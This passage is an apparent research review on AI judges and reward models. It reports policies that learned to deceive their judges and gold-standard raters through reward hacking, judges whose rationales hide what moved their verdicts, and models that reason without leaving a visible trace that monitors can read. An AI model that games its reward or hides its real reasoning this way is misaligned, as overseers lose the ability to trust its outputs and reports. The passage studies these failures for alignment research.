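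The same scalar model still scores highest in their comparison on the original RewardBench, with 95.1% against 92.1% for their best model. RewardBench 2 would be a harder test, but none of the five comparisons above includes it.

Scalar models also predict people's choices well. On the human preferences in PPE, DeepSeek's scalar model agreed with people 68.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, agreed 68.0% of the time, and Whitehouse and colleagues' larger judge agreed 66.3% of the time. One possible reason is that length and formatting sway people too. If so, a scalar model that has learned to reward a polished style will match people's choices on some pairs where a judge that ignores style will not.

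## Do explained scores hold up when another model is trained on them?

Scores from judges that explain themselves sometimes hold up better in training than direct scores, but the strongest evidence for this has a serious flaw. In the main experiment, policies trained with reasoning judges seemed to keep improving long after other policies had begun reward hacking. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the most successful policy had learned to deceive its judges.

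A fixed test can't reveal such a failure in advance, because it contains only answers that somebody has already collected. A policy in training keeps writing new answers and shifts towards whatever its judge scores highest, including anything the judge overrates. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a quirk that earns it a 9 when ordinary answers earn a 6. A test of 1,000 answers would include such an answer only about one time in ten. If training maximises the average score minus a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original policy, the ideal result is

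new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With β at 0.25, the quirk's 3-point lead multiplies its odds by e^12, or about 163,000, and 94% of the new policy's answers have it. With β at 1, the factor is only 20, so the quirk stays rare. But the stronger penalty also holds back real improvements. An honestly better answer that scores one point more becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, instead of 55 times.

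In actual training, policies learn to produce answers that their judges overrate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems. The judges gave a direct yes or no without seeing the correct answer. The table shows how the smaller policy changed over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
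|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded this policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy hardly changed. The flat result in the last row may therefore reflect the policy's limits, but the judges caused the falls in the other two rows. Judges that recognised right answers better at the start were generally fooled less, so accuracy on a fixed test gives some indication of how a judge will hold up in training. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge gave 0.82 out of 1 to a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge that wrote out the sum might have caught the mistake.

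### Reasoning judges against direct ones

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's scores hold up better in training if the judge reasons first. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at its highest thinking setting, as a "gold standard" in place of human preferences. They then trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3, on about 164,000 examples of its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9.

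The direct judges learned to output the gold standard's score and nothing else. The reasoning judges learned to imitate its written reasoning as well as its score, then practised with reinforcement learning, where the reward was

1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that missed by 3 points earned 0.89, and one that missed by the full 9 points earned 0. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5 to 10% to less than 1%.

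Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, on the judges' scores. They used the mean of each judge's score distribution as the reward, so the direct judges didn't lose information by printing a single number. The gold standard periodically scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The two kinds of judge scored similarly on a fixed test. The direct judge, with 14 billion parameters, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 87.8, and the reasoning judge, with 8 billion, reached 89.3. On this scale, 100 means perfect agreement with the gold standard and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

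In training they looked very different. Every policy trained with a direct judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold standard fell. With larger direct judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell with all four sizes. A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't prevent the fall either, at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried with the largest direct judge. A developer could stop training at the peak, but would need a better judge to find it, because the training judge's scores keep rising.

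Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving, as scored by the gold standard. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, only made the reward hacking less severe.

### What the most successful policy had learned

Policies trained with the larger reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Liu and colleagues found the reason by reading 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned a way of writing that misled the judge about the quality of its answers, and it used this consistently.

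The same outputs misled the gold standard, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to include a warning about them. They also misled a second judge that had played no part in the training. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.8%, though both are far more capable models. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. The other two policies did not reach the same level.

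The result was similar with pairwise judges. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of pairs, and the direct judge on 90.0%. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well by the gold standard, reaching 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, and it too had learned to deceive.

The judges were deceived even though they explained themselves first. The gold-standard judge reasoned at length before each score. For the hard prompts, the benchmark has GPT-4.1 write its own answer, compare both candidates with it and explain its view before giving a verdict. The pairwise policy still won most of those comparisons. A rationale can correct a judge that has overlooked an error, but if an answer misleads the judge about what the task requires, the judge's reasoning may lead to the wrong score.

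### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues also changed the judges in several ways to find out why the reasoning ones scored so well with the gold standard.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Average tokens of reasoning | Policies, as scored by the gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | 0 | Reward hacking |
| Direct, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | 0 | Reward hacking |
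| Reasoning, 8 billion, without the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | not given | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, low effort | 79.9 | 43 | Worse hacking than at medium effort |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, medium effort | 86.0 | 200 | Better, but below high effort |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, high effort | 89.3 | 982 | Continued gains |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, high effort | 85.9 | not given | Continued gains |

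Choosing the judge with the highest agreement on the fixed test would have meant choosing the wrong one. That was a direct judge given rubrics that the gold standard had written for each prompt, and policies trained on it still ended in reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had almost the lowest agreement in the table, yet policies trained on it kept improving.

Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. When judges learned to reason by reinforcement learning only, without seeing the gold standard's reasoning, the policies trained on their scores hacked them much as other policies hacked direct judges. An ordinary Qwen3 model that reasoned without special training brought very little improvement. Human preference data usually contain people's choices but not the thinking behind them, so reasoning judges that developers train on such data are closer to the judges trained by reinforcement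 learning only.

Longer reasoning helped, although the low-effort judge was also trained on less data, about 125,000 examples. Longer reasoning also takes a lot of compute. A full training run took about 120 hours, using 32 processors for the policy and another 32 for the reasoning judge.

### When the gold standard is a model

If the gold standard can give high scores to bad answers, a rising score from it doesn't show that the answers are getting better. Suppose it overrates answers that use one trick. A direct judge that imitates it imperfectly overrates the same trick and another of its own. If the policy finds the second trick first, the judge's scores rise while the gold standard's scores fall, and the researchers see reward hacking. A reasoning judge that imitates the gold standard more closely overrates only the first trick. When the policy finds it, both scores rise and the training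 looks successful, although the user gets a bad answer just as with the direct judge.

This interpretation fits the changes that Liu and colleagues made. Training a judge on the gold standard's own reasoning, and on more of it, should make the judge copy the gold standard more closely, including its weaknesses. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the direct judges than for the reasoning judges, because even a fallible gold standard gave low scores to what the direct judges rewarded.

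An experiment with a different gold standard had nearly the opposite outcome. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It answered without thinking first and was right on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges, some of which thought before answering, learned to imitate its choices and were then used to train policies to write stories.

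At every size, thinking judges agreed with the gold standard more often than direct judges did on a fixed test. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge had the higher peak rating under the gold standard. The average lead across all eight settings was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. Policies trained with thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. An earlier version of one thinking judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

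The two experiments may agree more than they appear to. In this one, the gold standard produced no reasoning to imitate, so the thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning alone, as the failed reasoning judges in the other experiment did. The direct judges learned by imitating the gold standard, which was also direct. In both experiments, the gold standard gave its highest ratings to policies trained with the judges that most resembled it. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that their direct judges and gold standard may share preferences that have little to do with what people like.

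Other checks give some reason to think so. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best versions of the policies, and the policies trained with direct judges won 42, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy began with the same line. The gold standard rated these stories highly when it scored them one at a time, but a person who asked for several would soon notice the repetition.

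### Good at ranking, less useful as a reward

A reasoning judge can also give poor rewards without any deception, because training needs more than a correct choice between two answers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human preferences. The generative models also learned from people's written reasons for their choices. They ranked answers much better than the scalar models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but the policies trained with their rewards were hardly better.

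On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's on 805 prompts. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained on the generative model's rewards won 31.4% of comparisons, and the policy trained on the scalar model's rewards won 30.5%. With 805 prompts, that 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

*RRC* attributes this to sharpening, which means that the judge's probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1 after it writes a rationale. To get rewards from a pairwise judge, researchers often have it compare each new answer with a reference answer and use the probability it gives to the new answer winning as the reward. Suppose four answers, from best to worst, get the probabilities in the table. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines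 how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages that answer.

| Answer | Probability of beating the reference | Signal to the policy | Wins against the other three | Signal to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.02 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

With probabilities, the policy learns to avoid D but learns almost nothing about which of the other three answers is best. The last two columns show the proposed fix, which counts how often each answer beats the others. A second version instead compares each answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers from an earlier policy. If the judge's preferences are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), the method overrules the one with the least support in repeated votes.

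The next table gives results for reward models with 8 billion parameters and a policy that reasons before answering.

| Source of rewards | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Scalar model | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| Generative, probability after reasoning | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Generative, probability without reasoning | 35.1% | 43.6% |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4% | 47.8% |
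| Generative, wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 48.6% |

MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems with known answers, so a policy can't score well on it just by writing answers that a judge rates highly. This makes the repair's gain on MATH-500 more convincing than its gain on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the reasoning made little difference on either test, perhaps because the judge kept a more useful spread of probabilities but also made more mistakes.

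Some of the gain may come from extra computation. With eight answers, eight anchors and eight votes, the judge makes 512 comparisons per prompt instead of 8. The main results also don't include a scalar model whose rewards came from wins against anchors, so they don't show how much of the benefit depends on the judge's reasoning. Ranking can also exaggerate differences. If A, B and C were equally good, counting wins would still reward one over the others by chance.

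The matched models in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* also show that a benchmark can be a poor predictor of how useful a reward model is in training. The explain-first model scored below both the scalar model and the hybrids on PPE's checkable questions. A judge model then compared policies trained for 100 steps with each reward model. The hybrid's policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the scalar model's policy and 56.9% against the untrained original, but only 51.5% against the explain-first model's policy.

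The paper describes the scalar result as overoptimisation. But with about 1,000 comparisons, the difference between 58.5% and 56.9% could be chance, so it is safer to say that the scalar model brought no measurable improvement. The runs were also short, at 100 steps. The deceptive outputs that Liu and colleagues found increased sharply only after at least 700 steps, so these runs could have missed a similar problem.

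A benchmark might better predict training results if its prompts resembled the ones used in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench 2 tended to train worse policies, while accuracy on the training prompts predicted policy quality better. But similar prompts aren't enough. Liu and colleagues drew their fixed test from the same collection as their training prompts, but the answers had changed, and the test still failed to predict which judges the policies would exploit.

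### What human readers preferred

Human readers can check whether a policy has improved or only learned to please model judges. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

The judge compared stories two at a time, at first on a single criterion. Every 100 steps, Motwani and colleagues added another criterion, which counted for half of the reward until they added the next. They aimed to change the target before the policy learned to exploit it. With a fixed rubric and separate scores for each story, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the original did not consistently improve. The two setups differ in both the scoring format and the schedule of criteria,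 so the comparison can't show which difference prevented the hacking.

In a small blind comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human readers were also more cautious than model judges. The readers preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.7% of cases and the original policy's in 8.7%, while the majority of four model judges preferred them in 63.3% and 13.3%. The readers called far more pairs a tie, but when they did choose, they favoured the trained policy about as strongly as the models did. The readers were not experts. Both this comparison and the one with the stories set a trained policy against its starting point, so neither tested whether readers prefer a policy trained with an explain-first judge to one trained with a direct judge.

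An explain-first judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built one that agreed with human judgments of stories only 68% of the time, yet they report that the story-writing model they trained with it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro in overall quality. If a judge's errors are random, 68% accuracy means it prefers the better story about twice as often as the worse one, which is enough to improve the model over thousands of comparisons. But a judge that is wrong on only 1% of stories, always because it overrates the same thing, gives the model an error to exploit.

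## Do the explanations report what moved the score?

A developer can find a judge's blind spots by reading its rationales only if they accurately reflect what moved the verdict. In the most direct experiments, judges changed their verdicts because of irrelevant labels and usually didn't mention the labels. But those judges gave their reasons after the verdict, and there is much less evidence about reasons given before it.

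### Planting a cause

Experimenters cannot directly observe why a model chose one answer over another, so they add a possible cause and test its effect. They keep two answers fixed and include a cue, such as a line saying that an expert wrote answer 1 and a student wrote answer 2. Then they swap the expert and student labels and run the model again. If the verdict changes, a faithful rationale should mention the label.

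Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in this way. It chooses answer 1 in 60 pairs when answer 1 has the expert label, and in 40 pairs when answer 2 has it. The net shift is 20 percentage points, but more than 20 verdicts may have changed. If the judge chose the expert-labeled answer both times in 25 pairs and the student-labeled answer both times in 5, then 30 verdicts changed.

The judge also writes 200 rationales, and 6 of them (3%) mention the label. At least 30 (15%) should mention it, because the judge gave two different verdicts on 30 of the pairs, and one verdict in each of those pairs must differ from the verdict it would have given without labels. Even a perfectly candid judge might not mention the label in every rationale, because the label made no difference to the other 70 pairs.

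Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by subtraction:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

If 4 of the 100 verdicts change on a plain repetition, the excess in the example is 26 points.

### Labels that judges don't mention

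*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. One set of labels dated each text to 1950 or 2025, and another attributed it to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. This net shift of 30 points was the largest in the study. Gemini's largest was 22 points, in favour of stories labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model. Some of the smaller shifts, such as Gemini's 4 points for the dates on stories, could be due to chance. None of the rationales mentioned a label; they discussed clarity, fluency or completeness. If GPT-4o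 had mentioned the date whenever it changed the choice, the date would have appeared in at least 15% of the rationales for the comparisons with the 30-point shift.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some judges did mention the labels, despite the paper's title. The table shows some of the results.

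| Judge | Label | Texts | Net shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old text | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Old or young author | Stories | 29 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old text | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old text | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
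| Gemma-3-27B | New or old text | Explanations | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Explanations | 3 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Black or white author | Explanations | 0 | 25% |

The date appeared in 57% of Qwen3's rationales for judging explanations but 5% of those for judging stories, although it moved the verdicts almost equally in both. Across all judges and labels, the average shift was about 18 points for explanations and 23 for stories, but the labels appeared in 10% of rationales for explanations and 2% of those for stories. Reading the rationales would therefore reveal less about the labels' effect on stories, even though that effect was larger.

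The ethnicity results show the opposite mismatch. Two judges often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but it hardly affected their choices. A mention doesn't necessarily mean the judge claimed to be influenced by ethnicity, because the count includes any explicit reference to a label and could include a remark that ethnicity is irrelevant. No judge mentioned gender, and it had no consistent effect on the verdicts, so the explanations were accurate in leaving it out.

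Both studies told the judge to print its choice first and a brief reason second, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice, and these results are about explanations written after the fact. Reasons written first may not be more informative, though. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict its answers to related questions. When language models made the predictions, reasoning written before the answer had no clear advantage over explanations written afterwards.

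The judges in both labelling studies are also old. Lukassen and colleagues tested five judges from 2026, which wrote a short explanation before each verdict. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 21 and 37 for two older models. But an emotional tone and invented citations swayed the newer judges as much as the older ones. Lukassen and colleagues didn't count how often the explanations mentioned these cues. Thinking first also made the small Qwen3 judges in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* less sensitive to planted details, but this doesn't show that their explanations reported the influence of those details more accurately.

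### Fixing the evidence before the score

Experimenters can easily plant labels, but in practice a policy can change only the text of its answers. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) therefore changed the writing as well as the labels in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries of the same document. In most tests, the same model had written both summaries, and their content was the same. The researchers then padded one with redundant text, or made its tone more confident without changing the facts.

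They compared three procedures. In the simplest, the judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation. In the second, it considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the procedure they propose, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on those four criteria and quotes the passages that support them. It can't change the notes afterward. It then scores each summary from the notes alone, and the scores decide the verdict. The table gives the range across the five judges.

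| | Simple verdict | Criteria | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4 to 11 points | 9 to 14 points | 0 to 2 points |
| Explanations whose language fits the padding | 30 to 55% | 48 to 70% | 15 to 26% |
| Shift towards the confident summary | 4 to 11 points | 8 to 14 points | 0 to 2 points |
| Explanations whose language fits the confident tone | 48 to 67% | 50 to 70% | 18 to 26% |

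The judges with criteria were the easiest to sway. A judge can use a criterion to justify rewarding an irrelevant feature, calling padding "completeness" or a confident tone "fluency". Such an explanation is hard to classify as faithful or unfaithful, because it refers to the feature that moved the verdict but misdescribes it, for example by calling repetition detail.

This result is weaker evidence against explaining first than it looks. Tapwal and colleagues say the notes on the criteria come before the verdict, but the output format in their prompt lists the verdict first. Only the procedure with fixed evidence clearly makes the judge write before it chooses, and that procedure was the most stable.

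Much of that stability came from ties. With no labels, the judges using fixed evidence called 82 to 94% of pairs a tie. That was reasonable for these summaries, since two people who checked 100 pairs judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties. But a judge that called every pair a tie would have appeared perfectly stable, so the test doesn't show how well the procedure detects a real difference.

The same paper's experiments with source labels are harder to interpret. When the researchers added labels, Gemma-2-9B with criteria declared ties in 22% of cases, down from 84%, and chose summary 1 in 68%. It chose summary 1 just as often after they swapped the labels, whereas a judge following the labels would have switched to favoring summary 2. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

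### Reading the decision before the reasoning

Another way to test a rationale is to check whether the model's decision was already determined before it wrote anything. Researchers can train a probe to predict the final decision from the model's internal activity at the start of the reasoning.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, did this for decisions to refuse a request rather than for reward scores. They used four open reasoning models and thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. The probe used only the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Given a random case that ended in refusal and another that ended in compliance, it ranked them correctly 84 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The word at that position predicted almost nothing about the decision.

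A good prediction doesn't prove that the model had decided. A probe could learn that prompts about explosives usually end in refusal, even if the model reached each refusal by reasoning. Ri and colleagues therefore also cut the reasoning short. They kept the first 20% of a chain of thought, had the model produce eight final responses from that point, and measured how much the outcomes varied:

variation = 4 × q × (1 − q)

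Here q is the share of responses that refuse. The result is 0 if all the responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model, and a 19-to-1 split would give 0.19. Whether the model would refuse was therefore mostly settled before the remaining reasoning.

Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Between 71 and 92% of these switches, which look like deliberation, had no detectable effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always moved the outcome in the same direction as the text.

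A judge may depend on its reasoning more than a model deciding whether to refuse a request does. The topic of a request often makes a refusal predictable, but a judge can't tell which of two long calculations is right without working through them. Ri and colleagues also cite other studies in which early predictions of a model's answer were much weaker on hard questions than on easy ones.

No study seems to have compared the preference that can be read from a judge before and after it writes a rationale. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar test on a reward model that reasons in internal states instead of words. The researchers stop this reasoning at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and measure which answer the model favours each time. A preference at 0% comes from the prompt alone. They also change one of the judging criteria to favour a particular answer, and compare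 the effect with that of a harmless rewording.

Other studies examine judges' internal activity at or before the verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that this activity predicts which verdicts will change when the answers swap places. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs where the more attractive answer was the worse one. The verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, but probes trained on human labels to read the same judges' internal activity were right 84.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes were still right 68.6% of the time.

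Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that three claims need separate evidence: that information can be read from a judge, that this information can change the verdict, and that the judge used it to reach the verdict. They show the first by training probes and the second by editing the internal activity of 41 judges, but do not claim the third. The same caution applies to a rationale, because a judge may correctly write that an answer contains an error even if the error did not affect its verdict.

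### Changing the rationale

The most direct way to find out whether a rationale affects the score is to change the rationale and see whether the score changes too. In the train example, the judge wrote that answer A had the wrong arrival time and then chose B. An experimenter could edit the rationale to say that B had the error instead. If the judge still chose B just as confidently, the sentence about the error probably had no influence on its choice.

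No study seems to do this systematically with a judge's own rationales. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other aims. Chiang and colleagues' judge scored far more accurately after reading GPT-4's rationales than after reading its own, so its scores depended on the rationale it read, though it had learned in training to rely on such text.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead reversed the criterion in the judge's instructions for 1,000 medical conversations, leaving the conversations and responses unchanged. For example, "recommends seeing a doctor" might become "does not recommend seeing a doctor". The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. If a judge largely ignores the criterion in its instructions,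 a rationale that cites that criterion probably doesn't explain its verdict.

Comparisons of judges with and without reasoning are also evidence. Thinking made one small judge 19 points more accurate on mathematics and code, so it must have changed at least 19 of every 100 verdicts, even if the written reasoning left out some of what moved the score.

### The stockings experiment

People also give plausible reasons that leave out what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their choices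 and instead name causes that seem plausible.

Later critics found this too sweeping. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that people sometimes do know why they acted, and that experimenters identify the cause by comparing groups or positions, a comparison participants can't see. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their current thoughts more reliably than the causes of something they have already done. That would make reasons given during a judgment more reliable than reasons given after it.

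Newell and Shanks also object that shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right, and may have kept preferring the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, position would have mattered only because it determined the order of inspection, and a shopper who said the last pair felt better could have been correctly describing the immediate basis for the choice.

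A label could affect a language model in the same indirect way. If the word "expert" makes an answer seem clearer, and the judge chooses it for its clarity, a rationale that mentions clarity is accurate but incomplete. The developer can't tell from it that removing the label would change the verdict. Experimenters can show the same judge the same pair again with only the label changed, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with shoppers.

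### Idle, incomplete and misleading rationales

Swapping labels can show that a rationale left something out, but not whether the rationale itself influenced the verdict. A rationale is idle if the judge would have reached the same verdict after different text. An incomplete rationale is true and influences the verdict, but omits another influence. A misleading rationale influences the verdict through a false claim or a reason that hides the real one.

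Suppose a judge praises answer 1 in 80% of its rationales when that answer has the expert label, and in 50% when the other answer has it. It chooses answer 1 after 90% of the rationales that praise it and after 20% of the others. The shares of verdicts for answer 1 are then

label on answer 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

label on answer 2: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The label moves the verdict by 21 points entirely through its effect on the rationale, even if no rationale mentions the label. An experimenter could check this by inserting the rationales written with the label on answer 1 into the prompts with the label on answer 2. The judge will still choose answer 1 in 76% of cases if the whole effect comes through the rationale, but only 55% if the rationale has no effect.

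In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) describe failures that resemble each of these cases. Their judges could run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. In an added note, the researchers falsely told the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

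In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent because the supposed expert had failed it. Most of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges were of this kind (67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7). The judge investigated and reached the right conclusion but didn't base its verdict on it, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a statistic looked suspicious and still adopted most of it in Pradhan and Goley's experiment. In other cases, judges invented evidence for the note's conclusion or stopped investigating once they found something that agreed with it. The smaller open judges did this more often.

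Three language models assigned these categories by comparing each run with one that had no note. The categories describe what the judges wrote and did, not what caused their verdicts. A judge that invented evidence might have changed its verdict partly because of that evidence, or it might have invented the evidence to justify a change it was going to make anyway. When a judge openly defers to the expert, its rationale may be faithful even though its verdict is wrong.

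Omissions are also hard to detect by reading. *Judging the Justification* (2026) deliberately damages rationales to test a method of scoring them. Removing key issues was harder for the combined score to detect than any other harmful change tested, including inventing evidence and reversing the verdict.

### Better scores with unfaithful reasons

A score can be more accurate even when the rationale given with it is unfaithful. For example, a judge may correct a wrong verdict by checking a sum in writing, but also favour answers labelled as expert, with a rationale that leaves out the label's influence.

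Relying on an unmentioned cue can even improve accuracy. Suppose experts wrote the better answer in 80% of pairs, and a judge that considers only content is right 70% of the time. The judge would gain ten percentage points by ignoring the content and always choosing the expert's answer, whatever reasons it wrote. But it would then fail on answers falsely labeled as an expert's.

Brown and colleagues observed something similar with their false notes. Since the note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, it was right whenever the judge had been wrong. After seeing the note, Sonnet 4.6 corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts. Of the corrections that Brown and colleagues classified, only about a third came from a better investigation. Telling the judge not to trust earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

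Training that rewards only correct verdicts does little to prevent this, because the reward is the same whether or not the explanation includes everything that influenced the verdict. The reasoning can therefore become more useful to the judge without becoming more informative about those influences.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Newer models may depend less on written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in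 which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Neither finding is specifically about reward models. But a judge that can check an arrival time without writing out the calculation has less need of a rationale to reach the right verdict. It could then write a correct calculation that doesn't affect its verdict, and a developer who read only the text couldn't tell that it had no effect.

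## Are right verdicts reached for the right reasons?

AI judges often pick the right answer for a poor reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of tips. The other explains that public speaking anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A judge rightly prefers the first answer, but only because bullet points are easy to scan. A policy trained on this judge could learn to use bullet points when responding to upset users.

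This judge's rationale may accurately describe the reason for its verdict, but the reason is a bad one. That is a different problem from an unfaithful rationale.

### Being right by luck

A pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time, while a guess at a mathematics answer that could be any whole number from 0 to 999 is right one time in a thousand. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that the high chance of guessing correctly makes right verdicts a noisy signal for training a judge to reason. If a judge writes eight rationales about a pair it doesn't understand, about four will end in the right verdict by luck, and training will make all four more likely.

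People who train models on mathematics avoid this by dropping multiple-choice questions or rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer, but a choice between two answers can't be rewritten this way.

The same paper measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences in which the annotators also wrote their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one, and a critique counted as flawed if the two agreed too little. A 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 gave flawed critiques for 44.2% of its correct choices. The figure was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare for every model.

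These percentages are shares of the correct choices, not of all choices. RM-R1 was right on 65% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so out of every 100 pairs, it made a correct choice with a flawed critique in about 29 and a correct choice with a good critique in about 36. Gemini was right on 82% of pairs, and both its choice and its critique were good in about 61 of every 100.

Luck can explain only some of these cases. Guesses between two answers are wrong about as often as they are right, so a judge can't have many more lucky verdicts than wrong ones. If its accuracy is a, the share of right verdicts that are lucky is therefore at most about

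(1 − a) / a

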